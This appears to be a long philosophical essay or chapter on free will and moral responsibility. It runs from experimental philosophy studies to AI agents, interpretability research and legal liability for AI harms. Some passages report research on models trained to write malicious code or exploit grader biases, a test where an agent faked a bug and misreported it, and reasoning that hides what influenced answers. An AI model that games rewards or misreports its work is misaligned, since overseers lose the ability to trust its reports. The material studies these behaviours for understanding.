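Other experiments have concerned determinism rather than particular causes such as a chemical imbalance. In 2005 Eddy Nahmias and three colleagues asked people to imagine a supercomputer that can use the laws of nature and the present state of the world to predict everything that will happen. In 2150, twenty years before Jeremy Hall is born, it predicts that he will rob a bank at 6 p.m. on 26 January 2195, and he does. Nichols and Knobe (2007) report in *Moral Responsibility and Determinism* that 83 per cent of participants said Jeremy was morally blameworthy. Two other stories produced similar results, which suggests that most people are compatibilists.

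Nichols and Knobe suspected that people were reacting to the crime and paying little attention to determinism. They described two universes to students at the University of Utah. In Universe A, earlier events completely cause everything that happens, including John's decision to have French fries for lunch. In Universe B, earlier events completely cause everything except human decisions. Over 90 per cent of the students thought our universe was more like Universe B.

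Some students then answered the abstract question of whether a person in Universe A could be fully morally responsible for their actions, and 86 per cent said no. Others read about Bill, a man in Universe A who burns down his house with his wife and three children inside so that he can be with his secretary, and 72 per cent of them said he was fully morally responsible. Since Bill can't be responsible if nobody in his universe can be, the two majorities contradicted each other. When a third group read only that Bill stabbed his family to death, 50 per cent said he could be fully responsible, so the difference was not just due to the longer story making people forget which universe Bill lived in.

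That result might have been due to the mention of a particular person, so Nichols and Knobe compared a man who rapes a stranger with a man who cheats on his taxes, each of whom had done it many times before. When the men lived in Universe A, a clear majority said that the rapist could be fully responsible, but most said that the tax cheat could not. When they lived in Universe B, most people said that either man could be. So the seriousness of the crime, or the feelings it arouses, seems to influence whether people think determinism is an excuse. These comparisons involved only about 40 to 45 students each, so the percentages are imprecise.

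People outside the United States give similar answers to the abstract question. In *Free Will and the Bounds of the Self*, Knobe and Nichols describe a study in which most participants in India, Hong Kong, Colombia and the United States said that nobody could be fully responsible in a deterministic universe.

### Causes that seem to bypass the agent

Nahmias has argued that many people who give this answer are not really incompatibilists. Readers learn that earlier events completely cause John's decision and that it "had to happen". They may conclude that he would have ended up with French fries whatever he wanted or thought, so that the causes of his lunch bypass his thinking. If determinism meant that, compatibilists would agree that it rules out responsibility. Nahmias and Dylan Murray called their account an error theory for incompatibilist intuitions.

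Knobe and Nichols call the evidence for this hypothesis impressive but doubt that participants simply misread the questionnaire. They cite a study in which people gave the same answers after the words about what had to happen were removed. In another, the story explained an agent's action by a chain of his own cognitive processes, each of which completely caused the next, and people were still reluctant to hold him responsible. The agent's thinking was plainly among the causes, so people who felt that he had been bypassed must have thought of him as something other than his thinking.

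If Nahmias is right, the answers about Universe A are much weaker evidence that people find incompatibilism plausible. But this would not refute incompatibilism, because the Consequence Argument is consistent with John's wants having caused his choice of lunch. The argument concerns whether any of the causes was ultimately up to him.

### John and his thoughts

Knobe and Nichols proposed that people have no settled view of where the self ends. When we look at someone from a distance, interacting with other people, we treat his body, thoughts and feelings as parts of him. When we look closely at how he came to do one thing, we are inclined to treat his thoughts and feelings as part of the situation he faces. He then seems to be what we have been calling an inner decider, a further thing that considers those thoughts and feelings and decides, like a president who listens to advisers and can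 ignore them all.

They tested the proposal with short stories about a man called John, asking people to rate from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with a statement. Thirty people in a New York park read that John's eye blinked rapidly. They tended to agree that John caused his eye to blink when the story said he was signalling to a friend (average 5.5), but tended to disagree when it said he was startled and upset (2.6). In another story, John's hand trembled because he thought about asking his boss for a promotion. Forty-one philosophy students at the University of Arizona agreed that his thoughts caused the trembling (5.8) but were much less willing to say that John caused it (3.76).

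People's answers seemed to change when they took a wider view. In a third story, a nerve disease makes John's arm twitch, and the arm knocks a glass off a table. Forty people in the park judged either whether John caused his arm to twitch (2.0) or whether he caused the loud noise when the glass hit the floor (4.8). They were more willing to say that he caused the noise than the twitch, even though the twitch produced the noise.

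In their last experiment, 43 Arizona students compared John with a computer, VQ5T, that has a robotic hand. In each case, moving the hand to the right would stop electric shocks to a rat. All of the computer's software directs it not to move its hand, and all of John's desires and thoughts, conscious and unconscious, are against moving his. The students tended to deny that the computer could still cause its hand to move (2.48), but leaned towards saying that John could (4.85).

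According to Knobe and Nichols, this explains why cognitive science disturbs people. A psychologist who explains a decision in detail encourages us to look closely, and so to expect an inner decider. But she mentions only mental states and the processes that act on them, so we conclude that the person did not really decide anything and can't be responsible. Knobe and Nichols argue that this worry comes from something fundamental in how people think about the self, and that philosophers are wrong to dismiss it as a muddle, though they do not claim that inner deciders exist.

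Participants in these new experiments judged what John caused, not whether he was responsible for anything. Knobe and Nichols connected these judgments to responsibility by supposing that people hold a man responsible only for what he himself caused. Cossara (2012), in *Cognitive Science, Moral Responsibility and the Self*, replied that the answers show how English speakers use the word "cause" and nothing about hidden theories of the self. On this account, we say that someone caused a movement of his own body only if he made it voluntarily, so it would be odd to say that a man causes his heartbeat. But we readily say that he accidentally caused something outside his body, such as a glass falling. People can therefore say that John caused the noise but not the twitch while meaning the same man both times.

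This is a simpler explanation of the stories about the eye and the glass. It does not explain the computer experiment, which Cossara describes without reinterpreting, but that experiment is weak evidence for an inner decider. John's average rating was less than one point above the middle of the scale, and some students may have thought he could change his mind, or found it hard to imagine someone whose every thought was against moving.

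Cossara also argued that the worry about cognitive science is confused. Even if cognitive scientists mention only states and processes, never a person who decides, it doesn't follow that nobody is responsible unless every genuine fact about people can be stated in the vocabulary of cognitive science, and he sees no reason to believe this. Similarly, a chemist's complete analysis of a banknote would not mention what it can buy, but nobody would conclude that the note was worthless. *A Naturalistic Vision of Free Will*, a reply to a later chapter by Knobe, adds that a scientific account of people can include their capacity to reflect on reasons and control their decisions accordingly.

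These replies work against the view that responsibility vanishes because scientists do not mention it, but they are less effective against worries about where a person's mental states came from. Knobe and Nichols begin with a picture in which earlier states produce later ones, in a chain going back to genes and environment. Galen Strawson's argument about the miser starts from the same picture and does not depend on which vocabulary we use.

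### When blame comes first

Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2012) describe an order of judgement in which learning about causes should change blame. People notice that something bad has happened and may be upset about it, but they don't blame anyone until they find out why it happened. Other researchers have found that moral judgements also influence what people think caused an event. Chakroff and Young (2015) report that people attribute more causal responsibility to those who do something morally wrong.

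In 1992 the psychologist Mark Alicke described a driver who was speeding home and had an accident that other conditions, such as an oil spill, also helped cause. Some participants read that he was hurrying to hide an anniversary present for his parents, and others read that he was hurrying to hide cocaine. Those who read about the cocaine were more likely to call him the main cause of the accident, although he drove the same way in both versions. In a 2008 experiment by Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser, a professor and an administrative assistant each take a pen from a receptionist's desk, and later she has none when she needs to write down an important message. The department allows assistants, but not professors, to take pens. Participants were more inclined to say that the professor caused the problem than that the assistant did.

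The answers about the pens may be reasonable. Hart and Honoré thought that we pick out as the cause whatever departs from what is normal, and the professor broke a rule whose purpose was presumably to keep the desk supplied. The answers about the driver are much harder to defend. A law against cocaine does nothing to prevent collisions, and people seem to have exaggerated his part in the accident because they disapproved of him.

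Disapproval can also make people look for causes outside the person. Cullen (2018) found in *When do circumstances excuse?* that highly prejudiced participants were much more likely than others to explain a sexual encounter between two men by citing something like a stressful event earlier that day. Across the experiments, moral attitudes often predicted people's preferred explanations far better than their beliefs about how much circumstances affect behaviour did.

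Hospitals and courts try to have an investigator establish the causes before someone else decides who is to blame. These experiments cast doubt on this procedure. A nurse's colleagues may call her the cause of an overdose partly because they already dislike her. But they would probably still agree about which vial she picked up and when, so dislike seems to affect causal judgments most when people have to select one cause from many.

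### Telling people that they have no free will

Some researchers have tried to change people's general beliefs about free will and then observed their behavior. In 2008 Kathleen Vohs and Jonathan Schooler gave some participants a passage in which the biologist Francis Crick argued against free will. These participants reported weaker belief in free will than those who had read a neutral passage from the same book, and were more willing to cheat on a test. Other researchers found effects on helping, aggression and prejudice.

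Punishment is one of the main topics of this research. New Hampshire Public Radio (2014) describes an experiment in which people read articles about either the neural basis of decisions or other subjects. One of the articles on decisions described a brain-scanner experiment like Soon's. Then, in what seemed to be a separate study, participants read about a violent crime by a high-school student. Azim Shariff and colleagues reported in 2014 that arguments against free will made people less retributive, much as Greene and Cohen would have expected.

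Several attempts to repeat such findings failed. *Manipulating belief in free will and its downstream consequences* (Genschow, Cracco and colleagues, 2022) therefore combined 145 experiments, 95 of them unpublished. According to Nautilus, an earlier version of the analysis covered more than 26,000 participants. Genschow and colleagues found that arguments against free will weaken people's belief in it and strengthen their belief in determinism, but found no evidence that this affects anything else, such as cheating, helping or punishing.

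These results fit Strawson's view that no general theory about causes would lead people to give up blame. But reading a passage by Crick is very different from living in a society that has stopped believing in free will. So Smilansky's fears about such a society may still be justified, and so may the hopes of people who think it would be kinder.

### Which influences ought to matter

Experiments like these can correct philosophers' claims about what everyone thinks. Robert Kane, an incompatibilist, wrote that most ordinary people start out as natural incompatibilists, while others have claimed that ordinary people are compatibilists. The responses about Bill and Universe A suggest that the same population can give answers that support either claim, depending on the question.

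These experiments do not show which answer is correct. Nichols and Knobe explained the conflict between the two answers to 19 people and asked them to choose. Ten decided that nobody in Universe A could be responsible, and nine decided that Bill was. Even if all 19 had agreed, they might have been wrong. People regularly make the same mistakes about probability, and Nichols and Knobe point out that they may do so by correctly following a faulty rule they all share. Likewise, two lines of equal length can look unequal to everyone with normal eyesight. Cossara makes the same point in arguing that the worry about cognitive science is not justified just because it comes from a stable part of human psychology.

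Psychologists can undermine a judgement by showing that it depends on something irrelevant. In a 1998 experiment, people who had watched a film of a bully beating a teenager later held negligent people in unrelated stories more responsible than people who had watched abstract shapes did. The film was not evidence about negligence, so judgements made after watching it deserve less trust.

Nichols and Knobe lean towards dismissing the answers about Bill in the same way, and suggest that horror at his crime stops people from applying their own incompatibilist theory. But this horror is a response to what Bill did, not to a film about someone else. Strawson thought that we cannot understand responsibility without such feelings, and Nichols and Knobe themselves mention studies in which people with impaired emotions gave bizarre answers to moral questions. Perhaps someone who thinks only about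 French fries has not yet considered what responsibility is. To choose between these views, we have to decide whether indignation helps people see that Bill is responsible, and we cannot settle that by counting their answers.

The American judges face a similar difficulty. Suppose one of them learns that she tends to take a year off a sentence when a witness explains an offender's psychopathy biologically. She can ask whether the testimony showed that the offender had less self-control than she had assumed. If it did not, consistency requires her to give the same sentence with or without the explanation. She could do that either by adding a year when a witness gives the explanation or by taking a year off when no witness does. To choose, she would have to decide what offenders with psychopathy deserve.

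## Describing an AI system's choice without an inner decider

The Arizona students were more willing to believe that John could overrule all his thoughts than that a computer could overrule its software, so they seem not to have expected a computer to have an inner decider. Yet people say that an AI agent "decided" to delete a file or place an order, which makes it easy to imagine something inside it that weighed the options. These agents are a good test of whether we need an inner decider to make sense of a choice, because engineers can record every step that leads to an agent's action.

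### One step of an agent's work

An AI agent usually consists of a language model and an ordinary program that runs the model repeatedly. The model is a mathematical function containing billions of numbers, called weights, which its developers set by training it on text. It takes in text and scores every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. The program selects one token, adds it to the text and runs the model on the longer text. When the tokens spell out a request to use a tool, such as a search engine or an ordering system, the program sends the request, adds the result to the text and continues running the model.

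Suppose a hospital uses an AI agent to keep its drug cabinets stocked. The text so far contains the hospital's instructions, a list of tools and a message that a ward is short of a painkiller. It also contains a stock record that lists the wrong solution for the ward, one that is ten times too strong. The agent can order more straight away or ask a pharmacist first, so the next token will be either "order" or "ask". The model gives "order" a score of 2, "ask" a score of 1, and every other token a score low enough to ignore.

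To turn the scores into probabilities, the program raises the number e, about 2.718, to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. Since e² is about 7.39 and e¹ about 2.72, the total is about 10.11. The probability of "order" is therefore 7.39 ÷ 10.11, or about 73 per cent, and that of "ask" is about 27 per cent. The program draws a random number between 0 and 1 and selects "order" if the number is below 0.73. It draws 0.64. Over the next few steps, the program fills in the drug and the quantity in the same way. It sends the order, the supplier's system replies that the delivery will come at six, and the program adds the reply to the text. The agent then writes to the ward that its painkiller is on the way.

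No part of this system makes the choice by itself. The model gives one token a score of 2 and another a score of 1, but it doesn't select between them. The program that sent the order would have sent the pharmacist a question if the random draw had selected "ask". The draw did select "order" over "ask", but the number drawn, 0.64, contains no information about painkillers, and the same random-number generator could be used in an agent that books flights.

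Developers can also reduce the influence of chance by dividing the scores by a number called the temperature. A temperature of 0.5 turns scores of 2 and 1 into 4 and 2, which raises the probability of "order" to 88 per cent. At the lowest setting, the program always takes the highest-scoring token. An agent that runs this way can still keep the cabinets stocked, so its competence doesn't come from the draw. The draw also doesn't make a machine the author of a choice, just as uncaused neurons didn't make Hage's man the author of his urge to buy an ice cream.

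Important steps also happen before the program selects a token. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) studied these steps in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, mostly using Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Such a model represents each position in a text as a long list of numbers, updates the list in a series of layers, and computes the scores for the next token from the final version. The researchers read the earlier versions with a method they call the "Jacobian lens". For each token, they find the direction in these numbers that, on average over a thousand texts, makes the model more likely to produce that token now or later. They can then list the words that the model's internal state disposes it to produce, and swap one for another.

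In one test, the researchers gave the model a line of verse ending in "night", and it completed the couplet with a line ending in "the coming fight". The lens already detected "fight" at the start of that second line. When they swapped "fight" for "light" inside the model, it ended the line with "morning light" instead of "coming fight". So a word the program had not yet selected was already influencing the words before it. If the hospital's agent decided anything, its deciding was the whole process that led to the order, as it was for the nurse who picked up the wrong vial.

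### Three descriptions of one order

We can describe the order as a computation. Someone who had the weights, the text, the temperature and the random number could work out why the program selected "order", and what it would have selected if the number had been 0.80. Engineers need such a description to reproduce a fault or to find out which change would remove it. But we can't judge from it whether ordering a painkiller without asking was sensible. It also represents the agent's responses to "We're nearly out" and "Please restock us" as two different calculations, which leaves out what they have in common.

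We can also describe the order in terms of the agent's goals and information. The agent ordered the stronger solution because it was trying to keep the ward supplied and its records listed that solution as the usual one. This is a reason explanation, and it lets us predict how the agent will handle future messages. It also suggests correcting the records as a remedy. List cites the computer scientist Tim Miller's observation that people who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened rather than something else. The agent's goals and information explain why it ordered the stronger solution rather than the weaker one, but they don't fully explain why it ordered instead of asking, since the same goals and information would have led to "ask" if the program had drawn 0.80.

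Finally, we can describe the order by who must answer for it. Somebody let the agent order drugs without approval, and somebody let a wrong entry into the stock records. This description lets the patient's family demand a justification, an apology or compensation, but it doesn't explain how the agent came to place the order. Who must answer still depends partly on the other two descriptions. Whoever keeps the records has more to explain if they misled an agent that otherwise handled orders sensibly, while the model's supplier has more to explain if the model gives "order" a high score whatever the records contain.

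None of these descriptions includes an inner decider, and adding one would not help us calculate the probability of "order", predict the next order, or find out who approved the arrangement.

### Free will without a little person inside

It remains open whether the hospital's agent really has goals or whether it is merely convenient to talk as if it did. List thinks it is a mistake to settle this by looking for a homunculus, a little person inside the machine who does the choosing, since humans have no homunculus either. He quotes Dennett, who described a person as roughly a hundred trillion cells, each a mindless mechanism, with no extra ingredient. If mindless parts ruled out free will, nobody would have it. List therefore applies the same three conditions to machines as to people: intentional agency, alternative possibilities and causal control.

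On List's account, a system meets these conditions if viewing it as a choosing agent explains what it does clearly better than any other view. A thermostat fails this test, as the simple chess program did. A system so complicated that no other explanation is practical might pass. List does not claim that any existing system passes, and he allows that free will may come in degrees.

List attributes free will to the system as a whole. A phone would not acquire free will by running an app, just as a person has free will but her brain does not. In the hospital example, the candidate for free will would therefore be the whole agent, not its model or random-number generator. List also answers the objection that AI systems act only when prompted. A hibernating animal is inactive for months but is still an agent when it wakes, and a military drone might watch a coastline for long periods and respond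 to threats that nobody had defined in advance. He does not think an agent must be conscious either. He thinks choosing requires goals, options and control, which a system might have without experiencing anything.

On List's account, the agent can have alternatives without the random draw. If the hospital sets the temperature to its lowest value, each exact text leads to only one next token. But many different texts could give the agent the same goals and information, and some of them might lead it to ask the pharmacist instead of placing the order. Both options would then be open at the level of its goals and information. Menges's objection to List's account of human choice applies here too. It is hard to see why the agent should be freer in placing this order because a slightly differently worded message would have led it to ask.

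A system does not pass his test merely because its behavior is too complex to calculate, although the test might seem to make free will depend on that limit, as it did with people. Nobody can track every molecule in a storm, but attributing goals to the storm does not improve our predictions. The test also requires an agential explanation to succeed where others fail. And if engineers learn to follow a model's workings, their explanations may still refer to something like information and plans, as the explanation of the rhyme did.

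The philosopher Frank Martela goes further than List. In *Artificial intelligence and free will* (2025), he uses List's conditions to argue that some agents built on language models already have "functional free will". One of his examples is Voyager, an agent that explores the computer game *Minecraft*, sets itself tasks and writes programs to carry them out. List finds Martela's approach broadly consistent with his own but dislikes the label, because it suggests these systems lack a superior "physical" kind of free will. List holds that free will exists only at the level at which we describe agents, not at the physical level.

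The philosopher Luciano Floridi more cautiously holds that AI systems display a new form of agency without human-like intelligence. In a 2004 paper, he and J. W. Sanders argued that something can be an agent at one level of description without having free will, mental states or responsibility. They granted that some artificial agents could have acted differently if they had chosen differently, but held that a mind requires special internal states that these agents lack. List suspects that they disagree with him less than it seems, because he means less by "free will" than they do. He seems right, since Floridi and List could agree about everything the hospital's agent did and would do, and still disagree about whether to say it had free will.

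The term "free will" matters because many people take it to imply responsibility. List holds that free will is necessary for moral responsibility but not sufficient, as his example of the great apes was meant to show. So even if the hospital's agent passed his test, we could not conclude that it was morally responsible for the order.

### Looking for goals inside the model

Some people think that a machine's agency exists only in the interpretation of whoever describes it. A description in terms of goals can be useful without being true, much as sailors can usefully call the sea angry. List treats this usefulness only as evidence of agency, and compares it to a driving licence, which is evidence that someone can drive but is not the ability itself. But a licence is good evidence only if an examiner has watched its holder drive. This suggests that we are missing a comparable check on the claim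 that a machine has goals.

Researchers can now test some claims about how a model's internal states affect its choices. Gurnee and colleagues showed Claude a series of past choices between A and B, ending in A. They told it that the last outcome had made it happy or sad, and instructed it to consider whether to repeat or switch its choice and then answer with one letter. When the outcome was happy, words such as "repeat" were prominent inside the model and it answered A. When the outcome was sad, words such as "switch" were prominent and it answered B. When the researchers swapped the two internal plans without changing the text, the model answered B after the happy outcome and A after the sad one.

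This is close to a direct test of List's condition of causal control, because the action changed when the researchers removed the state, as his first counterfactual requires. Other experiments suggest that such states also influence what the model does in a range of circumstances. When the researchers swapped "France" for "China" inside the model, its answers about the country's capital, language and continent all changed accordingly. However, in a larger set of such tests, the swap produced the expected answer in only 76 of 192 cases, or 101 when the researchers doubled its strength.

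Gurnee and colleagues also examined two models that researchers had trained to misbehave. The lens picked out "secretly" and "trick" in a model that tended to write malicious code, and "reward" and "bias" in one that exploited the biases of the programs that graded it during training. Such words could appear at the start of a response even when the output looked unremarkable, which suggests a standing disposition and not just a reaction to one request.

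These readings also need interpretation, because the lens gives a list of single words without showing how they fit together. "Trick" might belong to a plan to trick the user or to a suspicion that the user is tricking the model. The researchers knew which was more likely because they had trained this model themselves, but an investigator who found the same word inside the hospital's agent would not have that knowledge. Gurnee and colleagues also warn that the lens may miss a bad habit that training has made automatic. Still, these experiments make it harder to maintain that a model's goals are only a matter of interpretation. An interpreter could be wrong about whether a model planned to repeat its choice, and researchers can test this by swapping the plan for another.

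### Playing a character

If a language model has goals, they may differ between conversations. *Role play with large language models* (Shanahan et al., 2023) proposes thinking of a chatbot as playing a character. A model learns from the words of a great many people, so it can continue a conversation in many different voices. The paper illustrates this with the game of twenty questions. A person who says she has thought of an object normally has one in mind, but a model might produce the same sentence without having settled on anything. If we ask it to reveal the object, then go back to the same point in the conversation and ask again, it may name a different object that also fits all its earlier answers.

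On this account, the beliefs and goals we ascribe to a chatbot belong to the character it plays, as jealousy belongs to Othello and not the actor playing him. The hospital's agent would be playing a conscientious stock-keeper. But an actor who stabs someone on stage with a real knife has really stabbed him, and the hospital's order is just as real. Shanahan and his colleagues similarly pointed out that someone tricked by a chatbot into sending money would take little comfort in learning that it was only playing a swindler.

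List considers the related objection that a model's answers vary too much with the wording of a question to express beliefs. Critics have called such models "stochastic parrots" because they merely produce whatever is statistically likely to follow. List answers with an argument by the philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann that a system that needs to predict text about the world may do better if it has an accurate map of the world. Training for prediction could therefore produce something like beliefs as a by-product. Whether it has done so in a given model is largely a matter for experiment.

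When Gurnee and colleagues told Claude to think of a sport and then name it, "soccer" was prominent inside the model just before it answered "Soccer". When they replaced this with "rugby", it answered "Rugby". They took the reading immediately before the answer, so it does not show that the model would stick to one sport through a long game of twenty questions. In another test, they told it to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting. "Orange" was prominent inside the model during the copying, although the word was not in the sentence. So a model can hold a concept internally while it writes about something else. It may still fail to do so in twenty questions, but being a language model does not by itself imply that it will.

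Gurnee and colleagues also found some support for the idea of role play. A model that had learnt only to predict text showed no settled point of view. Further training gave it the point of view of the Assistant, the character that answers users' questions. The Assistant's reactions then appeared inside the model even while it was processing a user's message. When the trained model played some other character, words such as "fictional" appeared inside it. The Assistant therefore seems to be more than just another role, although it may have begun as one.

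The variation among answers does limit how far we can explain an agent's choices by its reasons. If the hospital's agent orders the drug when the message contains the word "urgent" but asks a pharmacist when the word is "pressing", we should be reluctant to say that it acted on a judgement about urgency. That explanation is much more credible if the agent behaves the same way across a hundred wordings of the same message.

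### What the agent gives as its reason

Suppose a manager asks the agent why it didn't consult a pharmacist, and it replies that the ward's need was urgent. The reply is more text that the model and the program produced one token at a time, and it may not match what led to the order.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how an earlier Claude model added 36 and 59. One part of the model estimated the rough size of the answer while another worked out its last digit, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. Wittgenstein would have recognised this as a pupil describing a way he could have reached the answer. The description shows that 95 is correct but doesn't explain how the model arrived at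 it.

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text can also leave out things that affected the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues, also at Anthropic, put hints about the answers into multiple-choice questions. They found that when a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint about 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek R1's about 39 per cent.

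People also misreport their reasons. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), by the neuroscientists Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, compares the model's account of its addition with human "choice blindness". In the best-known experiment, people chose the more attractive of two photographed faces, and the experimenter secretly handed them the other one. Most did not notice, and many then explained why they had chosen the face they were now holding. So an inaccurate account of one's reasons does not show that one had no reasons.

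An experiment by Gurnee and colleagues shows that a model's report can differ from its behaviour. They gave Claude a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" inside the model. When asked what language the passage was in, Claude answered "French", but when asked to continue the passage, it wrote in fluent Spanish. Its answer and its continuation evidently depended on different internal states.

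What a model writes about its reasons is sometimes among the causes of its answer. When the researchers suppressed the words that were most active inside the model, it became much worse at answering mathematical problems immediately. It lost less ability when it could write out the steps, presumably because the text held intermediate results that the model would otherwise have had to keep inside.

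The same researchers trained a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to state ethical principles if someone interrupted its work and asked it to reflect. They tested it without interruptions. In one test, the model had to report on the progress of an agent that had failed to find a software bug and had faked one. On a scale from 0 for admitting the fabrication to 1 for presenting it as real, the training reduced the average score from 0.25 to 0.07. When the researchers removed words connected with ethics and reflection from the model's internal states, the score rose to 0.22. This suggests that what a model is disposed to say about its conduct can affect that conduct. But the test used only 27 cases, and another language model graded the reports.

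In *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Vincent Müller (2020) distinguished explaining an AI system's output from expecting the system to explain its own reasoning. He thought the latter would require much more moral autonomy than we attribute to such systems. Language models now routinely explain themselves, apparently without that autonomy. His distinction is still useful, because a manager who wants to know why the agent ordered the drug should not just ask it. She can run it a thousand times with the word "urgent" in the message and a thousand times without. If the agent consults the pharmacist equally often either way, urgency was not its reason, whatever it said. We can often test an agent's reasons like this, whereas we could only guess what Davidson's nurse would have done if the patient had left his money to someone else.

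### Why a shared workspace is not a decider

Gurnee and colleagues interpret their findings using global workspace theory, an account of consciousness that Dehaene and Naccache helped develop. According to the theory, many specialised processes work in the brain at once, mostly without our awareness, and we become conscious of something when it enters a workspace that all of them can use. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, contrasts adjusting one's posture while reading, which happens unnoticed, with deliberately planning where to go shopping. Gurnee and colleagues argue that the words the lens picks out form a similar workspace in language models, because the model can report them, reason with them and use them for many tasks. They take no position on whether the model experiences anything.

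The evidence suggests that a workspace is not an inner decider. Dehaene and Naccache note that the model has no units dedicated to the workspace. It consists of patterns in the same units that carry everything else, and these patterns account for at most a tenth of the variation in the model's activity. The workspace also does nothing with its contents. Other parts of the model put words into it and draw on them, much as hospital staff use a whiteboard, though unlike the staff, these parts need not understand the words.

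When the researchers suppressed the workspace's ten most active words at every position, the model could hardly answer questions that required two steps of reasoning. But it still wrote fluently, answered ordinary multiple-choice questions and judged whether a review was favourable. If the workspace chose the model's words, suppressing its contents should have stopped the model from choosing any.

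The model's task affects which words enter its workspace. When researchers asked it to continue a passage whose next word had to be an adjective, it produced one, but the word "adjective" did not appear in the workspace. When they asked what part of speech the next word would be, "adjective" did appear. This suggests a less mysterious explanation than a decider that lets words in. Nobody yet knows what determines which words enter, just as most of the brain's workings were unknown when Ryle was writing, but not knowing how a mechanism works is not evidence of a decider inside it.

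The workspace may also be less unified than its name suggests. In the same collection as Dehaene and Naccache's commentary, the philosopher Patrick Butlin and three co-authors distinguish between a set of representations that a model can report and reason with, and a single stream in which they all influence one another. They think the experiments strongly support the existence of such a set but do not yet establish a stream. An inner decider would have to be at least as unified as a stream, and probably much more so. Neel Nanda, who leads a team at Google DeepMind that studies how language models work, reports in the collection that he independently reproduced the core results on the open-weights model Qwen 3.6 27B. He is convinced that models have something like a working memory, but has no strong opinion on whether it resembles the workspace in a brain.

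Even a unified workspace would not be a self that makes the model's choices, because a system can have the workspace without anything in it that functions as a self. Gurnee and colleagues report that the workspace was already present when the model had only learnt to predict text, before further training gave it the Assistant's point of view.

Engineers could still build an agent with a separate module that compares several plans and picks one, and people might call that module the agent's decider. But the module would pick by scoring the plans and applying a rule to the scores, and we could describe its choice in the same three ways as the hospital's order. Either the module would need a decider of its own, which leads back to Ryle's regress, or it would not, in which case the hospital's agent did not need one either.

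## Who answers for what an AI agent does, 2004 to 2026

Suppose the hospital's agent orders the stronger solution, a nurse injects the usual volume, and the overdose harms the patient. Nobody told the agent to order that solution, and nobody could have predicted the random draw that led to the order. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that when a machine that learns causes harm, there may be nobody we can fairly hold responsible, which he called a responsibility gap.

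### Machines that nobody fully controls

Matthias's argument has four steps:

1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if she knows enough about how it behaves and can control it.
2. With ordinary machines, someone usually meets this condition. The manufacturer fixes how the machine works and tells the operator how to use it. If the operator follows the instructions and the machine still does harm, the manufacturer is responsible. If she ignores them, she is.
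3. A machine that learns goes on changing in response to situations that its makers never saw. Neither they nor the operator can then predict or control everything it does.
4. So for some of the harm such machines do, nobody meets the condition in the first step, and it would be unjust to hold anyone responsible.

One of his examples was a lift that adapts to its passengers' habits and one day leaves an executive waiting so long that he misses an important meeting. Language models fit the third step slightly differently. Their weights usually stay fixed during use, but no programmer wrote the rules they follow, and they constantly process texts that nobody has tested them on.

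The first step is ambiguous because it doesn't specify what the person must control. The hospital controlled whether the agent could order drugs without a pharmacist's approval, and that may be enough to hold the hospital answerable, even though it could not control whether the agent would write "order" or "ask" on a given night. Similarly, a restaurant owner can't control each movement of her cooks, but she took on the job of running a safe kitchen, so she has to answer to the customers if they fall ill.

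This reply works better for some kinds of responsibility than for others. The owner may have to explain what happened, apologise and pay compensation even if she trained her cooks well and checked the fridges every morning, but she would hardly deserve blame. If a hospital had also taken every reasonable precaution, Matthias could say that a gap remains, since someone must answer for the overdose but nobody is to blame for it. He would be right, but nobody is to blame when lightning burns down a house either, and few people think that someone ought to be.

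A responsibility gap is more troubling if an organisation can create one. Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, use the term "ethics sinks" for arrangements in which responsibility gets lost. They argue that these sinks result from decisions about the design of the technology and the institution, and are not an inevitable result of bringing AI into a government office. Suppose an official has to approve 400 automated benefit decisions a day and can't check any of them. She lacks the control that would make it fair to blame her for a wrong decision, but whoever designed her job has that control. Schmitz and Bryson recommend keeping clear lines of human accountability and ensuring that staff can verify that a system works correctly.

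### The airline and its chatbot

Courts and legislators have mostly refused to let a machine's autonomy determine who must answer for what it does. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, used the chatbot on Air Canada's website to ask about bereavement fares. According to the chatbot's reply, customers could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the reduction within 90 days. According to another page of the website, the airline did not give the reduction after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay.

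In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it was not liable for information its chatbot had given. A tribunal in British Columbia took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which it called "a remarkable submission". It ordered Air Canada to pay about 650 Canadian dollars in damages. The tribunal asked whether the airline had taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and whether a customer could be expected to check one page of a website against another. It did not need to know how the chatbot had produced its answer.

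Lawyers expect American courts to agree. *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (Dickinson Wright, 2026) explains that an influential summary of American agency law does not count a computer program as an "agent", which in law means someone who acts on another's behalf, such as an employee. An employer can sometimes avoid liability by showing that an employee was pursuing his own ends. A company cannot use that defense for its software, because a program is an instrument of whoever uses it.

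California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, applies to lawsuits against anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm. These defendants may not argue in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Even if the AI did act autonomously, its autonomy does not excuse them. As in Kelsen's account of imputation, a norm determines where the inquiry stops. Defendants may still present evidence about causation, whether the harm was foreseeable, and how far other people were at fault.

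A contract can shift liability for a mistake without changing what caused it. Dickinson Wright reports that a leading AI provider's new terms make its business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. Such a clause may determine who pays for a wrong answer, but it would not normally stop an injured outsider, who never agreed to it, from suing the provider.

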